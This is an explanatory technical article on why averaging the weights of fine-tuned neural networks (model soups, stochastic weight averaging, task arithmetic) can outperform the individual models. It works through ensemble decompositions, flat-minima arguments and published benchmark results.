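# Why averaged neural network weights can beat the models they come from, and what this implies for safety behaviour

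## Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Weight averaging combines several trained neural networks of the same shape into one by taking the mean of each corresponding weight. The merged model often scores higher than the original networks, without any further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe merging as a mainstream part of building language models. Some of the models that people merge have been trained in safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Whether this behaviour survives the merge depends partly on why averaging works.

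A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. f(x; θ) denotes the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x. A classifier outputs a list of scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A language model works the same way, with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

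How wrong a network is during training is usually measured by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Its mean over a dataset is the loss, L(θ). The loss surface is the graph of L over all possible parameter settings. Training moves downhill on this surface in small steps, each computed from a random batch of examples. A connected low region of the surface is called a basin.

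Most of the networks that people average come from fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a network pretrained on a large general dataset and continues training it on a smaller one for a particular job. All fine-tunings of one pretrained model therefore start from the same point on the loss surface. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. Researchers commonly test image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on five shifted test sets. One is a fresh reproduction of the original test set. The others contain sketches, renditions such as paintings and sculptures, objects in varied scenes, and natural photographs that an older network misclassified.

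### Two formulas and what they cost

Take M networks, the members, with parameters θ₁ to θ_M. Weight averaging puts the mean inside the function, and the output ensemble puts it outside:

```
weight averaging:   f(x; (θ₁ + ... + θ_M) / M)
output ensemble:    (f(x; θ₁) + ... + f(x; θ_M)) / M
```

Averaging weights and averaging outputs both start with the same M trained models. To process an input, the output ensemble keeps all M sets of weights in memory and runs M forward passes, while the merged model keeps one set and runs one pass.

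If a network's output depends linearly on its parameters, averaging the weights and averaging the outputs give the same answer. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) that this is the case when fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer. Deep networks multiply parameters together, so the equality no longer holds. For example, in a toy network f(x) = b·a·x, the settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give f(x) = x, so averaging their outputs also gives x. Averaging their weights gives a = b = 0, and the network then returns zero for every input.

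Averaging the weights of real networks can fail just as badly. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting point, varying only the random order and augmentation of the data. For all but the smallest network, error on the straight line between the two sets of weights rose to the level of random guessing. Averages of separately pretrained language models also score close to random, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

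The height of the hump on that line is the loss barrier:

```
barrier(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α in [0, 1] of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂)
                  − (L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) / 2
```

Frankle and colleagues wrote this with classification error in place of loss and treated anything under 2% as no barrier. *Model Merging*, Crisostomi's doctoral thesis (2026), gives the version with loss. Two networks have linear connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. Song and Zheng subtract the loss of the worse endpoint (the worse of the two networks) instead of the mean, which matters when the endpoints differ in quality. If the endpoint losses are 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises steadily between them, the barrier is 0.2 by the formula above and zero by theirs. Crisostomi avoids the problem by restricting the definition to endpoints with similar losses.

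Fine-tuning two networks from the same starting weights usually removes the loss barrier between them. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that there is generally no barrier between two random runs from the same pretrained weights.

### Four practices under one name

People average weights in at least four situations, and a result from one does not automatically carry over to another.

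The members can be checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in a single training run. Stochastic weight averaging is the best-known method of averaging checkpoints.

The models being averaged can also come from fine-tuning one pretrained model several times on the same task, with different random seeds or settings such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The average of their weights is called a model soup.

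A developer can instead interpolate between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions that can classify photographs with no task-specific training. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's ImageNet score from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average score on the five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. The model halfway between the two scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, higher than either original. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same interpolation to small language models fine-tuned on mathematics. Reinforcement learning reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the interpolated model than when it started from the ordinary fine-tuned checkpoints.

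When models are trained on different tasks, the aim of merging them is to lose little accuracy on each task, and the merged model need not beat any specialist (a model fine-tuned on one task) at the specialist's own task. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. They add up the vectors for several tasks, multiply the sum by a scale λ, and add the result to the pretrained weights. With M tasks and λ = 1/M, this gives exactly the mean of the fine-tuned models' weights; a larger λ moves the weights further from the pretrained model in the same direction. Across pairs drawn from eight image tasks, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

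### Better than the mean, or better than the best

Reports that a merged model "beats its endpoints" mix up two claims: that it scores above the mean of its members' scores, and that it scores above the best member. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, call the margin over the mean the interpolation advantage.

Wortsman and colleagues noted in their interpolation work that anyone can get the mean accuracy of two models by tossing a coin for each input to decide which model to run. Beating the mean is also fairly easy to explain when the models share a basin. If the loss along the line between them is convex (bowl-shaped), the loss at the midpoint is by definition no higher than the mean of the losses at the two ends.

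Convexity does not guarantee that the midpoint has a lower loss than the better end, though, as *Model soups* points out. For example, losses of 0.2 and 0.6 at the ends and 0.3 at the midpoint are consistent with a convex curve. The merged model then beats the mean loss of 0.4 but is still worse than the better original model, which could have been used instead. To beat both ends, the line between them has to pass through a point better than either training run found, and convexity alone does not explain why it would.

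*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between the two claims. It merged four 70-billion-parameter language models built for function calling, which means producing correctly formed calls to outside software. The members scored 78.56%, 73.57%, 62.32% and 54.49% on the benchmark, a mean of about 67.2%. Averaging their weights equally produced a model that scored 68.33%, above the mean but about ten points below the best member. Choosing which members to include and tuning each one's share of the average raised the score to 80.68%. But the tuning procedure maximises the mean score over the benchmark's own categories, so some of the lead over the best member may come from selecting for that benchmark.

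### The model soups experiment

An experiment in *Model soups* made the stronger claim well known. After fine-tuning a model many times with different settings, researchers usually keep the run that does best on held-out data and delete the others. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, choosing the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, label smoothing and data augmentation at random, and then used the runs that would normally have been deleted.

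Their uniform soup is the plain mean of all 72. Their greedy soup chooses its members:

1. Score every fine-tuned model on a held-out validation set and sort them from best to worst.
2. Start with an empty soup and take the models in that order.
3. Average the next model with the members already in the soup, and score the result on the validation set.
4. Keep the new model if the score has not dropped. Otherwise leave it out.
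5. After the last model, return the average of those kept.

The validation set was about 2% of ImageNet's training images. The best single model always goes in first, so the greedy soup cannot do worse than that model on the validation set, though it could on the test set. The soup included five of the 72 models.

| | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
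| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |

On ImageNet itself, the uniform soup scores above the second-best model but 0.41 points below the best. Wortsman and colleagues found that uniform soups beat their best member only when every member was accurate. They attribute the failures to runs with high learning rates, which can end up separated from the others by an error barrier. The greedy recipe drops such runs, and its soup beats the best member by 0.65 points.

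Under distribution shift both soups gain far more, 3.6 points for the uniform soup and 2.9 for the greedy one. The "best" model, which scored 47.83% on the shifted sets, is the one that did best on ImageNet, so another of the 72 models might have done better on those sets.

In a larger experiment in the same work, the soup did beat the best single model both on ImageNet and under shift, by small margins. The greedy recipe kept 14 of 58 fine-tunings of ViT-G, a much bigger image model. Their soup scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% on average under shift. The highest scores of any single model, picked using the test results, were 90.78% and 84.68%.

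The interpolation advantage also depended on which models were combined. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the directions in which two fine-tuning runs had moved the weights from their shared starting point. Wider angles were associated with larger advantages, and varying the learning rate, seed or data augmentation produced wider angles.

### Soups in current language models

In early tests on four text classification tasks, the greedy soup improved on the best single fine-tuned model by 0 to 0.8 points. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for a one-billion-parameter language model built for mathematics. After pretraining, the team trained the model three more times from the same checkpoint, on about 6 billion tokens of high-quality data, with different shuffling seeds and learning-rate settings, and averaged the three results uniformly.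 On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the runs scored 67.4%, 66.2% and 64.0%, and the soup scored 68.4%. When the prompt made the models reason at length before answering, the runs scored 73.0%, 74.6% and 71.6%, and the soup scored 80.2%.

The one-point lead amounts to five problems and could be luck. The 5.6-point lead, or 28 problems, is less likely to be. The same soup did badly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where it trailed the checkpoint it started from by 17 points when answering without extended reasoning. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the example problems in the prompt had the wrong format for that test and that the soup was more sensitive to the mismatch.

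Soups have improved less on their members when those members differ in little more than random seed. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) averaged pairs from four fine-tunings of a small multiple-choice model. On average, the members scored 92.1% and the pair soups 92.5%, a gain within the margin of error. The best member scored 92.6%. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four runs of a model that reorders search results, three of them with the same seed. The soup tied the best run on one benchmark and beat all four on another, by amounts close to the variation between runs. These results fit the finding about angles, since averaging can change little when the runs are nearly identical, though these models also differ from Limite in many other ways.

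### The rival explanations

One explanation is that averaging the models' weights roughly averages their outputs, so the merged model works like an ensemble whose members' different errors offset one another, but it needs only a single forward pass.

Another explanation is based on flat minima. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) gives a version in which averaging may move a model to a flatter part of the loss surface, where a mismatch between the training and test surfaces harms performance less.

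A third explanation is that averaging cancels training noise. Khan and colleagues reason that training runs that use the same recipe differ only by noise, so if they are close together in the same low-loss basin, averaging them should give a model no worse than the best run.

All of these explanations require linear connectivity, and some researchers give it a larger role. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* suggests that a point between two solutions in the same basin is generally nearer the basin's centre, and that the centre may generalise better than either solution.

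## The case that weight averaging is a cheap ensemble

Researchers worked out in the 1990s why an output ensemble usually beats its average member. If the members lie close together in weight space, the merged model gives nearly the same outputs as their ensemble. Together, these two results would explain why weight averaging works.

### Why an output ensemble beats its average member

Suppose two networks estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. One predicts 8 and the other 13, so their squared errors are 4 and 9, with a mean of 6.5. Their average prediction is 10.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 6.25 is the variance of the predictions, because each lies 2.5 away from their average and 2.5 squared is 6.25.

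Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved that this subtraction is exact for any number of networks. If y is the target, f_m is the prediction of member m, and f̄ is the average prediction, then:

```
(f̄ − y)²        =  mean of (f_m − y)²   −  mean of (f_m − f̄)²
ensemble error  =  mean member error    −  spread
```

The proof takes a few lines. Write a member's error f_m − y as (f_m − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and square it, which gives

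```
(f_m − f̄)²  +  (f̄ − y)²  +  2 (f_m − f̄)(f̄ − y)
```

When we average over the members, the deviations f_m − f̄ add up to zero, so the last product disappears and the mean member error equals the spread plus the ensemble error. The identity also holds for weighted averages if the weights are positive and add up to one.

Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread the ambiguity. It cannot be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the mean of its members' squared errors, but it can be larger than the best member's. If the two networks had predicted 12 and 13, their squared errors would again have been 4 and 9, but the average of 12.5 would have had a squared error of 6.25. Both predictions are too high, so the spread subtracted from the mean error of 6.5 is only 0.25.

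Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. An ensemble also gains little if its members share a strong bias, because they then give similar outputs even on inputs unlike the training data. The spread of the members' outputs does not depend on the right answer, y, so anyone can measure it without knowing y. A large spread always means a large mean error among the members, since the ensemble's own error cannot fall below zero, but a small spread is compatible with any error.

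Krogh and Vedelsby also worked out how much weight each network should have in the ensemble. A network can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero. This is a reason to leave some models out of an average, as the greedy soup does.

### Why adding members stops helping

The identity describes one set of networks after training. Predicting an ensemble's performance before training requires averaging over all the ways training could go.

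Training a network many times with new random seeds, data samples or settings gives a range of predictions for each input. The bias is the gap between the target and the average of these predictions. The variance is their mean squared distance from that average. A single network's expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The covariance of two ensemble members is the mean product of their deviations from the average prediction. It is zero if the members deviate independently, and equals the variance if they always make the same prediction.

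Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, expressed the error of an ensemble in these terms. Leaving out noise in the labels, the result for M members is:

```
expected ensemble error = bias² + variance / M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance
```

The fractions come from counting pairs. Squaring an average of M deviations produces M² products, each divided by M². M of these products multiply a member's deviation by itself and contribute the variance, while the other M(M − 1) multiply the deviations of two different members and contribute the covariance.

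With a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, the variance and covariance terms for four members add up to 4/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.75, compared with 4 for a single network. With twenty members, the sum falls to 1.15. Adding more members never takes it below 1, because the variance term shrinks towards zero while the covariance term approaches 1. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* therefore suggests making the members as weakly correlated as possible.

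Subtracting the ensemble's expected error from a single network's gives the expected gain:

```
gain over a single member = (1 − 1/M) × (variance − covariance)
```

In the example this is 3/4 × 3 = 2.25, which is also the expected value of Krogh and Vedelsby's spread. The gain does not depend on the bias, so if every run tends towards the same wrong answer, averaging more networks trained the same way does not remove that error.

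Members from different training procedures can have different biases, so the encyclopedia entry *Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition* states the formula in terms of the members' average bias, variance and covariance. Biases in opposite directions can cancel. If the target is 10 and one kind of model predicts 12 on average while another predicts 9, their squared biases are 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5. An ensemble with one of each predicts 10.5 on average, so its squared bias is 0.25. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) calls the difference, 2.25, the disparity. It is zero when all the members come from one procedure, so only mixed ensembles can reduce bias in this way.

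### Cross-entropy and votes

The squared-error identity does not hold for cross-entropy, but Wood and colleagues proved that cross-entropy has an exact counterpart if the ensemble averages its members' logits before applying the softmax. The counterpart replaces the spread with the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This term depends on the members' predictions but not on the correct answer.

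Many ensembles average probabilities instead. Their loss is still never higher than the mean loss of the members, but how much they gain depends on which answer is correct. Two predictions that Wood and colleagues use as an illustration show the difference. One model gives answer A a probability of 0.7, the other gives it 0.97, and the only alternative is B. Averaging the logits gives A a probability of about 0.897, while averaging the probabilities gives it 0.835. The losses work out as follows:

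| Correct answer | Mean loss of the two models | Loss with averaged logits | Loss with averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.194 | 0.109 | 0.180 |
| B | 2.355 | 2.271 | 1.802 |

Averaging logits lowers the loss by 0.085 whichever answer is right. Averaging probabilities lowers it by 0.013 if A is right and by 0.553 if B is right, because it gives a less confident prediction, which helps mainly when the models are wrong.

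Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, describe the same contrast in terms of bias and variance. Averaging either logits or probabilities reduces the variance. Averaging logits leaves the bias unchanged, as with squared error, while averaging probabilities can raise or lower it. Wood and colleagues add that any rise in bias is smaller than the fall in variance, so the ensemble's total loss never exceeds the members' mean loss.

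Accuracy has no such guarantee. If three classifiers decide by majority vote, the ensemble does better than its average member when two are right and worse when only one is right, although the amount of disagreement is the same in both cases. Wood and colleagues proved that for right-or-wrong scoring, no way of combining the members makes the effect of disagreement independent of the correct labels.

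Voting amplifies whatever the members of an ensemble tend to do. If three independent classifiers are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is right 35.2% of the time.

More diversity is not always better, even for losses with an exact decomposition. Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units each) and larger ones (100 each) to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members were better individually. When only the number of networks varied, diversity predicted the improvement over the average member almost perfectly (r² above 0.99). In a separate experiment that varied the depth of ten decision trees, which also changed their individual quality, r² was only about 0.59.

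### From averaged outputs to averaged weights

The step from output ensembles to merged models uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its value, its slope and its curvature there. Let θ̄ be the average of the members' weights, and let δ_m = θ_m − θ̄ be the displacement of member m from it. Expanding the network's output around θ̄ gives:

```
f(x; θ_m) = f(x; θ̄) + g · δ_m + ½ δ_mᵀ H δ_m + smaller terms
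```

Here g holds the slopes of the network's output with respect to each weight, and H holds the output's second derivatives. The second derivatives of the loss, which measure flatness, are a different quantity.

Now average both sides over the members. The left side becomes the prediction of the output ensemble. On the right, f(x; θ̄) is the prediction of the merged model. The slopes g are the same for every member and the displacements add up to zero, so the terms g · δ_m cancel:

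```
output ensemble − merged model = mean of ½ δ_mᵀ H δ_m + smaller terms
```

The predictions of two members can differ in proportion to the distance between their weights, while the merged model's predictions differ from the ensemble's only in proportion to the square of that distance. Halving the distance halves the difference between the members' predictions and cuts the difference between the merged model and the ensemble to a quarter.

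The toy network f(x) = b·a·x illustrates this. If one member has a = b = 1.1 and the other has a = b = 0.9, they output 1.21 and 0.81 for x = 1, and their ensemble outputs 1.01. The merged model has a = b = 1 and outputs 1. The members' outputs differ by 0.40, and the merged model's output differs from the ensemble's by 0.01. With members at 1.05 and 0.95, these differences are 0.20 and 0.0025. In the earlier failure of the same network, with members at 1 and −1, both slopes are zero at the midpoint, so the curvature term accounts for the whole difference between the ensemble and the merged model.

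*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) used the expansion to connect stochastic weight averaging with ensembles, and tested the connection on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using members collected at intervals along one training run. The class-probability vectors of consecutive members were 0.126 apart on average, and those of the merged model and the ensemble were 0.079 apart. The second distance is smaller, as the expansion predicts, but still 63% of the first. The comparison also rather favours the merged model, because the average of a group is normally closer to each member than the members are to one another.

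The expansion works for any smooth output, so it applies equally to logits and to probabilities. A merged model therefore approximates an ensemble that averages logits and one that averages probabilities to the same order, and we cannot determine from the expansion alone which it resembles more. The accuracy of the approximation in practice has to be measured directly.

### The decomposition with a locality term

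Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combined the expansion with Ueda and Nakano's formula. They wanted to explain why weight averaging did so well under distribution shift, which they thought flatness could not do. For M members, the expected squared error of the merged model on the test distribution is:

```
mean over test inputs of
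    [ bias² + variance / M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance ]
+ a locality term of order Δ²
```

The locality term uses the expected value of Δ², where Δ is the distance between the average and the member furthest from it. Without that term, the expression is the error of the output ensemble.

The terms predict when averaging should help. The merged model should have the same bias as one of its members, so averaging should not help where bias causes most of the error. It should help most where the variance is large, and the gain should grow with the number of members. Lower covariance should also increase the gain, which is the formal reason for wanting members that make different errors. The locality term works against this gain, because training members more differently tends to move them further apart.

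The covariance can never exceed the variance, so the merged model's expected error is no higher than a single member's, apart from the locality term. Like Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, this result uses the average member as the baseline, not the best one.

The argument depends on three assumptions. One is that the loss is squared error, which Ramé and colleagues chose for simplicity while noting that the result may extend to other losses. Work by Wood and colleagues supports an extension to cross-entropy, provided the comparison is with an ensemble that averages its members' logits. An extension to accuracy, which is what the experiments measure, is harder to justify.

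The members' weights must also be close together. The theory gives the order of the locality term but not its size, so nobody can use it to work out in advance how close they must be. In practice, Ramé and colleagues require only linear connectivity, a different condition that does not by itself make the merged model's outputs match the ensemble's.

Finally, the members must be identically distributed, meaning that each is a random draw from the same set of possible training runs. Independent runs with randomly chosen settings satisfy this. Checkpoints taken in order from a single run do not, because later ones have had more training. Ramé and colleagues get around this by treating the checkpoints as randomly ordered, which leaves their average unchanged. Reordering does not help with models fine-tuned for different purposes, because their biases differ. The merged model's bias is roughly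 the average of theirs, so a bias that only one of two members has should survive at about half its size.

### Which distribution shifts averaging should help with

Distribution shift can take at least two forms. The inputs can change while the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to recognise drawings. Or the relation between inputs and answers can change, so that a clue that used to point to one answer now points to another. Ramé and colleagues call the former diversity shift and the latter correlation shift. (The "diversity" in diversity shift belongs to the data and not to the members.)

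They link new kinds of input to variance by treating the network as very wide, in which case its predictions behave like those of a well-understood statistical model called a Gaussian process. The variance at a test input then depends on how similar that input is to the training examples. In the simplest case, where the training examples hardly resemble one another, the formula is:

```
variance at x = K(x, x) − (1/λ) × sum over training examples s of K(x, s)²
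```

K(x, s) measures similarity, and λ is the similarity of a training example to itself. Suppose that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. If a test image has a similarity of 0.8 to one training example and zero to the rest, the variance of the network's output across runs is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the similarity is 0.1 instead, the variance is 0.99. The training data determine the output only near the examples, so separate runs disagree more on inputs that are less similar to them. Averaging can remove some of this disagreement.

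A change in the relation between inputs and answers mostly raises bias. If all the runs learned from the same misleading data, they will tend to make the same mistake, and their average will make it too.

Unfamiliar inputs can also raise the bias. Ramé and colleagues include a separate bias term for test inputs of a kind absent from the training data, where the data doesn't determine the right answer. All the runs might extrapolate to the same wrong answer, so averaging should help with these inputs only to the extent that the runs' predictions differ.

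### Tests on unfamiliar images

Ramé and colleagues tested these predictions on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures in four styles. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that had already been trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested it on artworks. They combined two to nine sets of weights, either from one run or from separate runs that shared a starting point but used moderately different settings.

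The merged models' accuracy closely tracked that of the corresponding output ensembles and was slightly but consistently higher. With 20 separate runs, the merged model scored 67.3%, the ensemble 66.1%, and a single model 62.9%.

The close tracking supports the ensemble explanation, but that explanation doesn't account for the merged model's 1.2-point lead. If the merged model were useful only because it approximates the ensemble, we wouldn't expect it to do better. Something in the neglected second-order terms must be helping, and Ramé and colleagues leave a full analysis of this effect to future work.

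The diversity of a pair of members was the number of test images that only one got wrong, divided by the number that both got wrong. In groups with a higher ratio, the merged model beat its members' mean accuracy by more. The slope rose with the number of members, reaching 0.297 per unit of diversity for nine. The formula predicts a rise, since the factor 1 − 1/M grows from 0.5 for two members to 0.89 for nine. A measure of diversity based on the networks' internal features gave the same pattern.

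This is a correlation, and Wood and colleagues' measurements show that diversity can change together with the quality of the members. Ramé and colleagues made a more controlled comparison between 60 sets of weights from 60 separate runs and another 60 from a single good run. They ranked each group by validation accuracy and averaged the best M, raising M from 1 to 60. Both averages started at about the same accuracy and improved as M grew, but the average over separate runs, which were also more diverse, gradually improved more. This advantage has limits, because averaging members trained too differently can produce a model worse than any of them.

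Varying the training objective helped too. Ramé and colleagues trained some models the ordinary way and others with one of two methods designed to handle multiple domains. The average of 60 models scored 67.7%, 68.4% or 68.2% when all used the same method, and 69.1% when the group mixed all three. Lower covariance could explain the improvement, and so could partial cancellation of biases, since the models no longer all come from the same training procedure.

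### Tests on DomainBed

The main test used DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections, including OfficeHome. Each collection has several domains, and researchers hold out each domain in turn for testing while training on the others. Ramé and colleagues trained 20 models for each held-out domain and repeated this over three random splits of the data.

They tried two ways of starting the final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. It could start from random values, or from a linear probe, which means training that layer alone while the rest of the network stays fixed. The linear probe gives all the runs a better common starting point, so their weights move less during fine-tuning. The accuracies, averaged over the five collections, were:

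| | Random final layer | Linear-probe start |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, best of 20 on validation data | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Average of checkpoints from one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Weight average of 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

With the linear probe, averaging the weights of 20 models raised accuracy by 2.0 points over a single model and did slightly better than ensembling their outputs. With a random final layer, the output ensemble did slightly better than the weight average. This fits the locality term, because the runs with a random final layer end up further apart.

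Results varied across the five collections. On TerraIncognita, 20 runs with a random final layer scored 48.9% when their weights were averaged and 51.0% as an output ensemble, against 48.3% for a single model. Ramé and colleagues attribute the weight average's lower score to a few bad runs. Using the greedy recipe to choose which runs to average raised that score to 50.5%.

Going from 20 to 60 runs raised the measured gain on the linear-probe result from 2.0 to 2.4 points, an increase of 20%. Ramé and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger number of members, but their own formula predicts an increase of only about 3.5% if variance and covariance stay the same. In that case, the gain over a single member is proportional to 1 − 1/M, which rises from 0.95 to 0.983. Accuracy need not follow a squared-error formula exactly, but the 60 runs also came from three different splits of the training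 data, which would make them more diverse and lower their covariance. Ramé and colleagues mention this as a further reason for the improvement.

The gain from averaging checkpoints from one run is harder to interpret. With the linear probe, it was 1.5 points over a single model, three quarters of the gain from averaging 20 separate runs, even though such checkpoints are much less diverse. This could still be an ensemble effect if predictions fluctuate a good deal during a run, because averaging the checkpoints would then remove much of the variance. But a flatter minimum or the cancellation of training noise would also produce a gain, and these scores do not distinguish between the three explanations. The clearest support for diversity is the additional half point from using separate runs.

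### A correlation that reverses

ColoredMNIST is a test on which the decomposition predicts no gain from averaging. It consists of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured so that colour is a clue to the class. The strength of the clue varies between three domains. A given colour usually goes with the same class in two of them, and with the other class in the third. A model trained on the first two domains can do well on them by relying on colour, but it will then usually be wrong on the third.

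Ramé and colleagues chose their models using validation data from the training domains, as a developer with no access to the test domain would have to do. On the reversed domain, the results were:

| | Accuracy on the reversed domain |
|---|---|
| Single model | 10.3% |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | 9.9% |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 10.6% |
| Weight average of 60 runs | 10.3% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%. The models had all learned to rely on colour, so they made the same errors, which averaging could not cancel. The output ensemble's failure matters most for the theory because an output ensemble does not need its members to be close in weight space, so distance between them cannot have caused the failure.

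Methods that look for clues whose relation to the answer stays the same across domains can do better on this problem. Two of them, IRM and Fishr, reached 58.5% and 58.9% when Ramé and colleagues allowed model selection to use data from the reversed domain. The uniform weight average stayed at 10.6% under the same rule. Selection raised ordinary single models to 21.5%, so some runs relied on colour a little less than others, but averaging all 20 lost that advantage.

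Averaging lowered scores slightly on the two domains where colour keeps its usual meaning. When the domain with the strongest normal association served as the test set, a single model scored 71.5%, the output ensemble 71.0% and the average of 20 runs 69.1%. Shared bias can explain the lack of improvement but not a loss of more than two points. The ensemble of the same models lost only half a point, so most of the loss came from averaging the weights instead of the outputs. These runs used a small convolutional network in place of the pretrained ResNet-50, and their weights may have been too far apart for the approximation to hold.

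## The case for flat minima

Averaging checkpoints from a single run worked well on DomainBed, even though such checkpoints make similar errors. One possible reason is that averaging finds flatter minima and that flatter minima do better on new data. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly.

### From the edge of a basin to its interior

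Ordinary training lowers the learning rate until the weights settle. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps them moving:

1. Train the network normally for about three quarters of the usual time.
2. Continue at a constant, fairly high learning rate, or lower the rate repeatedly and jump back up each time.
3. Save a copy of the weights after each epoch, or at the end of each cycle.
4. Average the copies. If the network has batch normalisation layers, run the training data through it once more to recompute their statistics.

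*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* explains geometrically why the moving weights rarely reach the middle of the low-loss region. Under simplifying assumptions, they behave like random draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the minimum. Almost no draw lands near the centre, because small deviations in many weights add up to a large distance. If a million weights each deviate by about 1, the draw is about √1,000,000 = 1,000 from the centre. The average of ten independent draws would be only about 316 away.

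Being nearer the centre of a flat region helps if the training and test loss surfaces do not line up exactly. Suppose a network has one weight, and its training loss is zero between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside that range. The test loss has the same shape but is zero between −1.3 and 0.7. A weight of 0.9 has zero training loss but lies on the steep part of the test loss, while a weight of 0 has zero loss on both.

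The researchers compared the two kinds of solution on a 164-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, moving the weights away from each solution in ten random directions. Training loss and test error both rose more slowly with distance from the SWA solution. The ordinary solution had a slightly lower training loss, but its test error was about 1.5 points higher.

The contrast was larger along the line joining the two solutions. The ordinary solution was near the edge of a wide flat region, with a steep rise just beyond it. Test error rose in every random direction from the ordinary solution but fell towards the SWA solution, so checking a few random directions can miss one that lowers the error.

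SWA improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 for several networks:

| | Ordinary training | SWA, same training time | SWA, 1.5 times the training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| ResNet-164 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |

These results show that averaging made the solution flatter and more accurate, but not that one caused the other. In another experiment, a Wide ResNet trained at a constant learning rate throughout had checkpoints that were about 65% accurate, and averaging their weights produced a model that was 81.7% accurate. The researchers explain the gain by saying that training oscillates around an optimum and averaging lets it converge, which is close to the noise explanation.

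Developers still explain the benefit of averaging by lower variance and flatter minima together. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives both reasons for the strength of its language model, which averages the last six pretraining checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and is stronger than any of them. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) instead treats averaging as a way to reduce noise that may replace lowering the learning rate.

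### A bound for unfamiliar domains

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, extended the flatness argument to distribution shift. For a loss between 0 and 1, they proved that with high probability:

```
loss on the test domain  <  highest training loss within distance γ of the weights
                          + ½ × mean divergence between training and test domains
                          + a term for the limited amount of data
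```

The first term is small when the training loss is low and stays low at nearby weights, so a flat minimum gives a smaller bound than a sharp one with the same training loss.

The bound is far too loose to predict an actual loss. Its last term contains √(ln N / m), where m is the number of training examples and N is the number of regions of size γ needed to cover the parameter space. For a network with 23 million weights, even if γ is half the width of the whole space, N is 2 to the power of 23 million, so ln N is about 16 million. With 10,000 training images, the square root is about 40, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The theorem gives a reason to seek flatness, but it cannot be used to estimate how much flatness helps.

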